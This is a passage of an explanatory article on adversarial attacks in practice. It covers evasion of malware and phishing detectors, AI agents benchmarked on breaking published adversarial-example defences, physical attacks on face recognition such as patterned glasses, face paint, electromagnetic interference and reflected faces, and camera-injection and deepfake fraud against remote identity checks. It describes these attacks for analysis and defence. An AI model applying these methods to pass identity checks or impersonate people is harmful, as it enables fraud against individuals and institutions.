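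Any one attempt is unlikely to succeed, but people share what works. If one trick in 1,000 gets past an app and 5,000 people each try a different one, about five will succeed. Once one of them posts the trick online, everyone else needs only one attempt. A limit of ten attempts per person would stop an attacker who needs 800 queries from one account, but it would do very little to stop people who share tricks.

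Experts who improvise can also beat defences designed to resist attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 malware contest in which some participants entered detectors and others altered 50 malicious programs to get past them. The best detector stopped 77% of the altered programs and had a layer to counter attackers who query it repeatedly. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program, a well-known technique that requires no gradient.

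### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and Norton, also looked for computed attacks outside contests. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

In the study that NIST's taxonomy cites, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers, which for example compare logos or look for login forms, to score how likely a page is to be phishing. It passes uncertain cases to a human analyst. The researchers restricted their search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two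 of the researchers went through screenshots of these, looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped at 100 candidates after viewing about 4,600. The detector had been uncertain about most of the others for innocent reasons, such as a company's new logo.

They then recorded how each of the 100 pages might have confused the detector:

| Technique | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
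| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several techniques. All of the techniques can be done with an ordinary image editor. The eight pages with altered backgrounds resemble an example from the 2014 warning, in which a web page's background patterns mislead an image classifier. However, there is no sign that anybody computed the patterns on these eight pages.

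Another industrial case, Facebook's defence against spam, suggests why attackers might not bother with gradients. A spammer who wants to post a forbidden picture has to get past four layers. The first detects automated behaviour, the second detects fake or stolen accounts, and the third detects activity unlike that of normal users. The fourth contains the classifiers that judge the picture itself. Most attacks without access to the model depend on sending many queries in a short time, and the first layer blocks programs that do this. A spammer who fails usually cannot tell which layer stopped him. Facebook may ban him, remove the post, show him a puzzle or wait. The same picture can get different responses on different occasions, so a gradient estimated from them would be close to useless.

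In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than the optimisation. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

Others have come to similar conclusions. Evtimov and colleagues judged that unsophisticated attacks on the systems they studied were more likely than computed adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues wrote that computed attacks had not posed a significant threat to complex systems outside research laboratories. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*,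 the most practical attack on network intrusion detection is to make changes blindly, without queries or any knowledge of the model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because only the phishing study examined a sample of what attackers had sent.

That study could easily have missed a computed attack. It covered only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so an attack that made the detector confidently call a phishing page harmless would never have reached an analyst. The reviewers also worked by eye, and nobody can see a pixel change of 1/255 on a screenshot. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the 100 pages, and that perhaps only the attackers could settle it. They argue that attackers would not bother to compute an attack when blurring a logo works, which is plausible but does not rule out exceptions.

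Computed attacks may also go unreported. A company that discovers one has little to gain from publishing it, and a search of an incident database can find only what somebody has reported and labelled with the search terms. According to KDnuggets' *Machine learning adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb* (2021), hardly anybody tracked such vulnerabilities in real applications. Computed attacks could therefore occur without leaving a public record, but this is not evidence that they have occurred.

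An attacker can automate the search without computing gradients, as the evolutionary searches did. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises this possibility for its own target and assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same strategy as one with gradients, but choose the changes at random. So even if the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" is true, some attackers may still have used a program to search.

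The evidence so far suggests that attackers usually improvise against phishing filters, and probably against other systems too. Nobody knows how rare computed attacks are. They are most likely where an attacker can copy the network or test it in private, and the operator is also least likely to notice them there.

Most research on these attacks has not tested real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their tests, only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included experiments on real systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) still described a gap between the threats academics study and how organisations use AI.

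### Handing the search to an AI system

Computing an attack on an unfamiliar classifier used to require a specialist, but AI agents (language models that can run programs and revise their own work) can now do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. It included 51 implementations from researchers' own code and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within a fixed limit per pixel (8/255 for colour photographs). An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

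Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, did best on the real code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences (21%). It also broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real defences (the paper gives both figures).

The agents had to follow the steps a human expert would take: get the classifier to run in a standard form, make it produce a gradient, try one gradient-sign step, and then repeat the step many times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the apparent protection came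 from awkward code, which agents that are better at programming would probably overcome. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current agents may well do better.

The attacks cost $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. At the lower price, attacking all 75 defences would cost about $38, or roughly $1.50 for each one broken, not counting the work of building the agent. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents started from a library of known attacks on language models and devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 existing methods in tests with full access to the models.

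These results show that computed attacks have become cheaper in the laboratory, but they don't show the same for attacks on deployed systems. In both studies the agents had access that an attacker on a working product usually lacks. They did not have to obtain the network, stay under a query limit or make a pattern that still works when captured by a camera. Carlini and colleagues warn that production code differs from research code and is often far larger. Cheaper optimisation would also save little if Berlin is right that most of the expense is in building the tools around it. Agents that write software might reduce that expense too, but neither study measured this.

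## Can a disguise or a printed pattern fool face recognition?

Disguises and printed patterns can fool face recognition in laboratory tests. Researchers and volunteers have worn printed glasses or face paint, or held a phone to their chin, and networks have failed to recognise them or mistaken them for somebody else. Most of these tests used open models, which anyone can download and study. The few tests on commercial products gave mixed results, and none took place on a system in use at a real door or border.

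### From a face to a similarity score

The software in a face recognition lock first finds the face in the camera's picture. It cuts the face out, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and shrinks it to the network's input size, such as 112 by 112 pixels. The network turns this picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. It is trained so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart.

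The software compares the new embedding $a$ with a stored embedding $b$, usually by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

If two embeddings are drawn as arrows from the same point, this is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the tenant's lock works like this, with a threshold of 0.4. Her similarity to her stored embedding is 0.7, so the door opens. A stranger's similarity to it is 0.1, so the door stays locked. If he can raise that to 0.4, the lock recognises him as her, which is called impersonation. Dodging is the opposite, where a person lowers the similarity to their own stored embedding below 0.4. This would only lock the tenant out of her home, but it is useful where a system is looking for someone, such as a shop camera that compares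 every visitor with a list of banned customers.

In this example both attackers have to shift the similarity by 0.3, but dodging is usually easier because turning the embedding in almost any direction works. Suppose the embeddings have 512 numbers and a disguise turns an embedding by 60 degrees in a random direction. Its similarity to any stored embedding then roughly halves, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 and, with so many dimensions, a random direction rarely points towards a particular face. The banned customer drops from 0.7 to about 0.35 and is not recognised. The stranger at the tenant's door drops from 0.1 to about 0.05, further from the threshold. A turn of 18 degrees would be enough to let him in, but only if it were directly towards the tenant's embedding.

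### The printed glasses of 2016

In the best-known test, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with patterned glasses frames. They began with image files, where changing pixels anywhere on the face by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels let them dodge recognition or impersonate someone else every time. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, which would obscure such small changes. So they changed only the frames instead of the face, because the frames could carry strong colours while covering about 6% of the picture.

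To impersonate a person $t$, their program used gradients to find the pattern $r$ that minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r, t) + \kappa_1 \, \text{TV}(r) + \kappa_2 \, \text{NPS}(r).$$

Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, and $L$ is small when the network identifies the altered photograph as $t$. Summing $L$ over many photographs favours patterns that still work when the attacker moves slightly. TV is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which a camera may not capture, and NPS is large when the pattern contains colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight these two terms. For dodging, the program instead maximised the network's error on the attacker's own identity. A run took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and a pair of frames cost about $0.22 to print.

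Three of the researchers wore the frames and kept a neutral expression at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without exterior windows. They had built the two target networks from a published face recognition network. One could recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three attackers. Both networks gave a confidence score for each known person instead of comparing embeddings. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack worked. The last column counts an impersonation only if its confidence reached a threshold that made ordinary false accepts rare or absent (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

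| People known to the network | Attacker | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | 97% | The 24-year-old man | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
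| 143 | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in at least 80% of the photographs in every case. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom, and two of the six attempts never passed the threshold. A burglar who needs to pass as one particular tenant cannot switch to an easier target, so the average success rate is of limited use to him.

The younger man could not dodge the smaller network until he wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. In the group of ten that included the three attackers, only his training photographs showed glasses. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat glasses as a sign of him, a shortcut that would have made this attack harder.

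The attackers knew the design and all the internal numbers of both networks, and they controlled the lighting. Someone facing a commercial lock would rarely have either advantage. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internals they did not know. They trained it to recognise the same ten people and used its answers to guide a search. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each, and glasses with random colours were enough to avoid recognition in several images. However, they drew these glasses onto image files and uploaded them, so the result does not show that the glasses would have worked in front of a camera.

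They also tried to stop the software from finding a face in the first place. They targeted the Viola-Jones detector, which was then the most popular program for this step and whose code is public. They evaded it with 19 of 20 photographs by changing the face, and with all 20 when they first added accessories such as a wig or a winter hat. They again tested this only on image files.

The 2016 frames were garish, and people could tell them from real ones. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a second network on pictures of ordinary glasses so that it would generate more natural patterns. The new frames also succeeded at impersonation about 70% of the time on average, compared with 31% for earlier methods. But the attackers still needed full access to the target network.

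### Avoiding recognition

More recent attacks try to do without this access. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns on a phone that the attacker holds near the mouth. They set up a commercial face recognition camera for the test but could not inspect its software. They instead used three open networks as substitutes to compute each pattern for one person's face, and hoped that it would also work on the camera.

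Five volunteers each received five patterns per method and tried every pattern five times. The best version stopped the camera from identifying them correctly in 56% of the trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. According to Leonenkova and colleagues, a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not have this effect. The version without the smoothing that printed patterns need succeeded in only 48% of trials, although they had expected it to work better on a phone. The difference is ten trials out of 125 per method, so it may be due to chance.

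The same patterns affected two other systems very differently. They reduced the similarity between a person's clean and altered pictures to between 0.15 and 0.17 on the small network MobileFaceNet, but it was still between 0.76 and 0.78 on Face++. At the invented threshold of 0.4, only MobileFaceNet would have failed to match the pictures, although similarity scores from different systems are not strictly comparable. Leonenkova and colleagues reported only the similarities for these two systems, so it is unclear whether either would have rejected anyone.

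The camera test is the closest of these studies to a deployed product, but it covers only one camera and five people. It also shows only that authorised users can make the camera fail to recognise them, which would not help a burglar get through a door. The same method might help a banned customer avoid recognition, but he would have to hold a brightly patterned phone against his face as he walked past the camera.

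Face paint leaves the hands free, although it is even more conspicuous. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that would work on any face and be easy to paint. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, so the program only had to set the widths, angles and colours. They painted 20 participants, spending 5 to 10 minutes on each pattern, and took 1,120 photographs in several poses, with and without paint.

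Ten open models correctly matched photographs of the same person 99.5% of the time on average when the person wore no paint. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the best computed pattern reduced it to 80.2%. Results varied widely between models. One version of the network FaceNet fell to 48.7%, while five of the ten models stayed above 90%. Someone who does not know which model a camera uses therefore cannot predict whether the paint will help.

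The paint worked much less well on real faces than in an earlier simulation, for which Borsukiewicz and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to add the same patterns to existing photographs. In the simulation, the best pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2%. The real photographs were well lit and of high quality, which made recognition easier, and the paint might do better against a poor street camera or a system that has to search millions of faces. Several participants reported that Apple's Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were painted, but the researchers did not measure this. They also concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and protect anonymity better.

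An attacker can disturb the camera instead of changing the face. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a 9 cm-wide copper loop around a Samsung phone and sent a radio signal through it. The signal disrupted the timing of the front camera's sensor and covered the picture with faint coloured vertical lines. The equipment cost about $3,400, but they estimate cheaper parts would reduce this to about $400.

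They filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, with and without interference, and ran seven recognition programs on the video. The table shows how often each program failed to match two frames of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 strangers.

| Program | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |
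| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figure comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. Of the five open models built for faces, two were unaffected and three got only slightly worse. The VeriLook result is more worrying because companies can buy and use this software. VeriLook failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people and on none for the other 39.

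There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka compared frames from the same video, whereas a real lock would compare a disturbed frame with a clean picture stored earlier. The loop was also at most 3 cm from the phone. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe an attacker who has someone else's phone and wants to open it, but a failure to match would keep the phone locked.

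### Passing as somebody else

The simplest way to closely match the tenant's embedding is to show the camera a photograph of her. Many systems therefore first run a liveness check with a classifier called an anti-spoofing model. They often check image quality next, before comparing the faces.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, shone coloured light on printed portraits to get them past a face recognition system with an anti-spoofing model. A program searched for a colour that made this model classify the portrait as a living face. The program adjusted only the amounts of red, green and blue, and received only the model's classifications. In simulation, it needed 34 queries on average to fool the model with a fixed picture. Finding a colour that also worked under different angles and brightness,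 and kept the image quality high, took 24,315 queries.

The physical test used iPhone photographs of the lit prints, which were fed to open models on a computer. The light source and tripod cost less than $38. Coloured light raised the share of prints that fooled the anti-spoofing model from 7% in ordinary light to 96% with the best arrangement of lamp and camera.

Cao and colleagues report an 88% success rate against the whole sequence, but their definition is ambiguous. They describe the figure as a share of the photographs that had already passed the first two checks, which, read literally, would mean that at most about 84% of all the photographs got through. A single shade of purple that worked on many portraits had an overall success rate of 87% with the lamp at a 30-degree angle, but only 42% with the camera at that angle.

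This attack fools only the anti-spoofing model. The portrait does show the victim, so the face matching gives the right answer. A system that only matched faces would have accepted the print in white light.

Commercial anti-spoofing models were much harder to fool. Cao and colleagues tested products from two unnamed companies with 500 valid photographs taken under coloured light. The photographs fooled one product in 10.6% of cases and the other in 3.2%. Because access was limited, they used random colours instead of searching for the best ones, so a determined attacker might do better. The products also had other safeguards, such as requiring the photograph to include the area around the face, which could reveal the edge of the paper. It is hard to tell how much the colours contributed without a rate for the same prints in white light.

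An attacker can also mix two faces with a theatre trick from the 19th century called Pepper's Ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects an image that the audience cannot see directly. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, put a sheet of glass at 45 degrees in front of a camera and laid a tablet on the table below it. The camera saw the attacker through the glass and, on top of him, the reflection of the target's face from the tablet. Its picture was approximately

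$$I_{\text{camera}} = (1 - R)\, I_{\text{attacker}} + R\, I_{\text{target}},$$

where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in this setup. If both faces are equally bright, the target contributes only 9% of the brightness. If the tablet is ten times as bright, the contributions are 0.91 and 0.90, so the two faces are about equally strong. Fitzsimmons and Czajka varied the brightness over this range.

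This experiment again used no living people. A laptop displayed the attackers' faces, taken from photographs of 100 people, and five open models processed 8,482 frames. The network ArcFace accepted a false identity in 32.75% of frames, but usually not the one the attacker had chosen. The table separates the two outcomes at thresholds that let 5% and 1% of strangers through.

| Network | Chosen target, 5% threshold | Somebody else, 5% threshold | Chosen target, 1% threshold | Somebody else, 1% threshold |
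|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |

Both thresholds are very lenient. NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 is 500 times as strict as the 5% setting. At that setting, a random face compared with 100 people would match five of them on average, so it is not surprising that a blurred mixture resembles an uninvolved person. At the 1% setting, the reflection never made ArcFace report a match with the chosen target. It still made buffalo_l do so in 7.3% of frames, which could be enough for an attacker if the software checks many frames of video.

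Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the attack got past three anti-spoofing models, which accepted 80% to 95% of frames as live when the reflection was at full strength. But the same models accepted 90% to 95% of frames with no reflection, even though those frames showed a laptop screen. The models were already bad at detecting screens, so the test provides little evidence about whether the reflection would fool a good one. The setup also lacked a structured-light depth sensor, which some face recognition devices have.

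### Outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a crime committed with a computed pattern. They tested attacks and did not search for crimes, so this is weak evidence that no such crimes have occurred.

The nearest thing to evidence from practice is a survey by Cao and colleagues of 40 anonymous people, recruited online, who worked in the industry. Half of them claimed that customers had already reported attacks with visible changes, which included coloured light, patches, patterned glasses and anything else a bystander could see. The answers do not show whether anyone had computed a pattern, whether the attacks worked or whether anyone lost money. Most respondents thought visible attacks were more harmful than invisible ones, and nearly all thought they were easier to carry out. All agreed that an attack is a threat only if the equipment is cheap.

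Most criminals have little use for computed patterns, because they can cover their face to stay anonymous, or use a photograph or replace the camera's signal to pass as someone else. A pattern is more attractive where bystanders would notice a mask, which is the situation Sharif and colleagues considered in 2016. They noted that a person the system failed to recognise could plausibly blame error or chance.

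## How do fraudsters pass identity checks done by selfie?

Banks, tax offices and many other services check people's identities online, usually by asking for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the customer's face. Fraudsters have passed these checks with forged documents and with software that made still photographs blink and nod. Spanish police accuse a man of using software to replace his face with other people's during live video calls.

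In a remote check, the camera is in the applicant's own phone or computer, so a fraudster can tamper with it at home for as long as he likes. To feed a video into the tenant's door lock, an attacker has to reach the wire behind a camera that someone else installed.

### The steps of a remote check

Suppose the tenant applies for a bank account from home. The bank's app asks her to photograph her identity card, and software checks whether the card looks genuine. She then records a video of her face, and the app may ask her to blink or turn her head as a liveness check. A face recognition network compares a frame of the video with the photograph on the card. If the similarity is above the threshold and nothing else looks suspicious, the bank opens the account. Some companies do the check on a live video call, with an employee watching.

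*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examines a common design in which the phone takes the pictures and a server verifies them. The server receives only data, so the bank has to trust that the data came from a camera.

False material can enter at several points:

| Step | What the bank assumes | What may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Document photograph | The card is genuine and belongs to the applicant | The card is stolen, forged or made with AI |
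| Selfie video | A camera has just recorded the applicant's face | The camera recorded a mask, print or screen, or software replaced its signal |
| Liveness check | A video that passes shows a living person | The check accepted a fake |
| Face match | The photograph on the card shows the person named there | Both pictures show the same wrong face |
| Decision | Each application comes from a different customer | One person sent many applications and disguised the device and network |

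Fraudsters either put a mask or print in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or replace the camera's signal (an injection attack). An injection attack would fail if a bank employee took the picture with the bank's own camera, though a good mask might still work.

A face match is weaker evidence for a bank than for a door lock. The lock compares a visitor with pictures of the tenant that the installer took, while the bank compares an applicant with a picture that the applicant supplied. A fraudster can change the face in the video to fit a stolen card, or forge a card to fit the face in the video. He can also invent a face and use it for both. The two pictures then match closely, and raising the match threshold would not help, because they do show the same face.

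The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes how attackers combine these methods. They prepare a document, make a matching video, replace the camera's signal with that video, and disguise their devices and internet connections. The disguise matters most to someone opening many accounts, since a bank might notice 50 applications from one phone.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

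The best-known criminal case is from Shanghai. Chinese companies need invoices issued by the State Taxation Administration, and the authorities use these invoices to track payments and reduce tax evasion. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, citing the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a criminal group registered a shell company and used it to issue fake invoices to clients. To do this, the group had to get past the face recognition of a government-run identity platform.

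The group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths. An unnamed suspect said they then used a specially prepared phone whose camera did not start during the check, so the platform received the video instead and accepted that he was in front of the camera.

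Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The prosecutors valued the pair's fake invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million).

The prosecutors' figure is the value written on the invoices, and a client has no reason to pay the full value of an invoice for a sale that never happened. If clients paid 5% of it, for example, the pair would have received about 25 million yuan, or $3.8 million. Later accounts often treat the full sum as the pair's takings. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that they had "netted" it. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities that repeats the account in the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, says they fraudulently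 collected $77 million. None of these accounts gives the price clients actually paid.

The fraud seems to have involved a separate trade in fake faces. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on a press conference by the Hongkou prosecutors, describes what is evidently the same case, although it names nobody. The prosecutors found the people who made the videos while pursuing a very large invoice fraud. They had used the same method to help others get past identity checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. They were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information, which is a different offence from issuing false invoices.

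Biometric Update, again citing the South China Morning Post, reported that online services that defeat face checks cost 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38). BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes another group of suppliers, in Guangzhou, who received prison sentences and fines for selling personal data that let buyers make fake face recognition videos.

### Did the video exploit a classifier?

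An injection attack arguably does not exploit the classifier at all. The fraudsters used photographs of the people they were impersonating, so a network that compared the faces would have been right to report a match. The mistake was to assume that a camera had just recorded those people.

Suppose a fraudster uses a fake app to trick a bank customer into recording a selfie video in which she blinks and turns her head, then injects the recording into her bank's identity check. Everything in the video is real. If the bank asks for the same movements every time, no classifier could reject this video without also rejecting the ones she records for the bank herself.

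Some security researchers take this view. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* distinguishes the robustness of the learned models, which earlier work had studied, from the design of the procedure around them. *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, presents the tax fraud as an example of the vulnerabilities that come with new software.

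The fraudsters in Shanghai, by contrast, had only still photographs rather than genuine recordings, and the platform accepted animated versions of these photographs as living people. If its liveness check was a trained classifier, this was a false accept. The operator wanted the network to detect living people, but it had apparently learned to detect faces that move in certain ways. AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", which fits this reading.

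That label is still doubtful, because nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered the videos to exploit a weakness in a particular network. The liveness check also may not have been a neural network. A simple program that measures whether the eyes close and the mouth opens would have passed the videos too, and its measurements would have been correct. In that case the designer wrote the wrong rule, and no training was involved.

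Both readings may apply to the same attack, since the face match can be right while the liveness check is wrong. Cao and colleagues tested printed portraits under coloured light, which had the same effect, although they were in front of a camera. The distinction matters for repairs because a better liveness classifier might have caught the animated photographs but would not stop a fraudster with a genuine recording.

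With face swaps, it is harder to say whether the network made a mistake. A swapped face copies the victim's features but follows the attacker's movements, so it is not a picture of either person. One could say that the network correctly recognises the victim's features, or that it should have noticed that the face was artificial, depending on what the operator meant it to do.

### The arrest in Murcia

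In August 2026, Spain's National Police announced they had arrested a man in Murcia who allegedly impersonated people in video calls. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that he made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. He targeted a company that issues digital certificates. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) explains that people use these certificates to prove who they are online and to make electronic signatures legally recognised in Spain and other EU countries. Police believe he wanted the signatures for later frauds.

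According to the police, he appeared in the calls with a forged identity card while software changed his face in real time to match the card's photograph. The card was a presentation attack. He lit it with household spotlights fitted with coloured bulbs and moved it in front of the webcam to imitate the shimmering security features of a real one. The change to his face was closer to an injection attack, because it happened after the camera had recorded him.

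During one call the software lagged, and for barely a second the company's security staff saw the man's own face instead of the victim's. This lag was only part of what led to his arrest. The investigation began after the company reported a series of suspicious requests. Police also followed his emails and payments, and found more than 320 phone lines used in 24 devices. Most of the lines were registered under stolen identities, and police traced their purchase to shops in Murcia. He is charged with repeatedly falsifying official documents, but no court has yet ruled on the charge.

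Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) notes that police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. Europa Press writes that the fraudster impersonated multiple victims, but this could mean that he obtained certificates or only that he appeared in calls under their names. The case therefore gives no success rate. It also does not show that he fooled a neural network, because people were watching the video.

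Even a low success rate could have been enough for him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 38 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.95^{38} \approx 0.86.$$

In practice the attempts were probably not independent, since staff who have become suspicious of one call will look more closely at the next.

### What the available tools can do

Lag is a common weakness of face-swapping software. World Economic Forum researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also send the result to another program as if it came from a camera. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial expressions well. Most of the tools were made for entertainment or other creative work.

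The researchers took these findings from the tools' websites and documentation and did not test the tools. Sellers may exaggerate what their products can do, and fraudsters may now be able to get much better software than was available in early 2025. *Unmasking Cybercrime* claims in its summary that some tools can already imitate a face in real time well enough to undermine online identity checks, but a review of documentation can't establish that.

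The researchers also examined eight tools for replacing a camera's signal. Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most seemed unable to reliably defeat modern checks that give the applicant unpredictable instructions and test whether the app or phone has been tampered with. They did not try the tools against every commercial product, so this is a cautious general judgement.

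Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, is more pessimistic and argues that simple instructions, such as to blink or turn the head, no longer offer meaningful protection. The two views are compatible. A check that only requires a blink is much easier to prepare for than one that varies its instructions and also inspects the phone, so an operator would need to know which kind it has bought.

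### A bank account and a railway station

Moore presented two demonstrations at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026. For the first, he opened a real bank account for a person who did not exist. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* reports that he made a false identity document with a commercial image tool and used an AI tool to inject a video that passed the liveness check. He then closed the account and told the bank how he did it. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news site, the bank has since blocked that method.

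This shows that at least one bank's working system accepted an invented person. It is stronger evidence than a laboratory test on open models because Moore had to get through the whole process, including the document check. But the published reports don't include the bank's name or the number of attempts he needed, and one case is weak evidence of how other banks would have done. ESET also sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about such attacks. The face match probably worked correctly, because the document and the video would have shown the same invented face.

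In the second demonstration, at London's Waterloo Station, Moore spoke to security staff about a controlled test and had himself added to a watchlist of faces that trigger an alert. He then walked through the monitored area while face-swapping software put Tom Cruise's face over his own in the camera feed. The recognition software, a commercial product from Corsight, did not flag him. According to WeLiveSecurity, UK police use the same system.

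In the test, the software received a video of Tom Cruise's face and correctly did not match it to Moore. Moore's actual face was unchanged, so the test does not show that a wanted person can walk past a police camera unrecognised. A wanted person who tried this would first need access to the station's video feed, and someone with that access could also replace the feed with an old recording or switch it off.

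The demonstration is still useful to whoever runs the cameras, because it shows that an altered feed can produce ordinary-looking footage and no alert, so staff might not notice anything wrong. The tests with phone patterns and face paint are more relevant to evading a camera without altering its feed.

### How often does this happen?

US banks report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) described an increase since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes. Its analysis found that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made with generative AI. They used the accounts to receive and launder money from other crimes, such as cheque fraud and loan fraud.

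Banks often discovered the fake documents when they reviewed a customer's file again, which suggests that many had passed the first check. Others came to light through unusual account activity, such as money moving out as soon as it arrived. FinCEN also lists warning signs during the check itself. An applicant may claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another means of communication, and some verification software can detect a webcam plugin that plays a prepared video.

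Reports can increase without an increase in fraud, because banks may have become better at spotting deepfakes or more inclined to suspect them. Fakes that nobody notices also go unreported. Many of the cases involve forged documents and don't necessarily include a fake selfie video. FinCEN asked banks to mark future reports with a common search term, which should make them easier to count.

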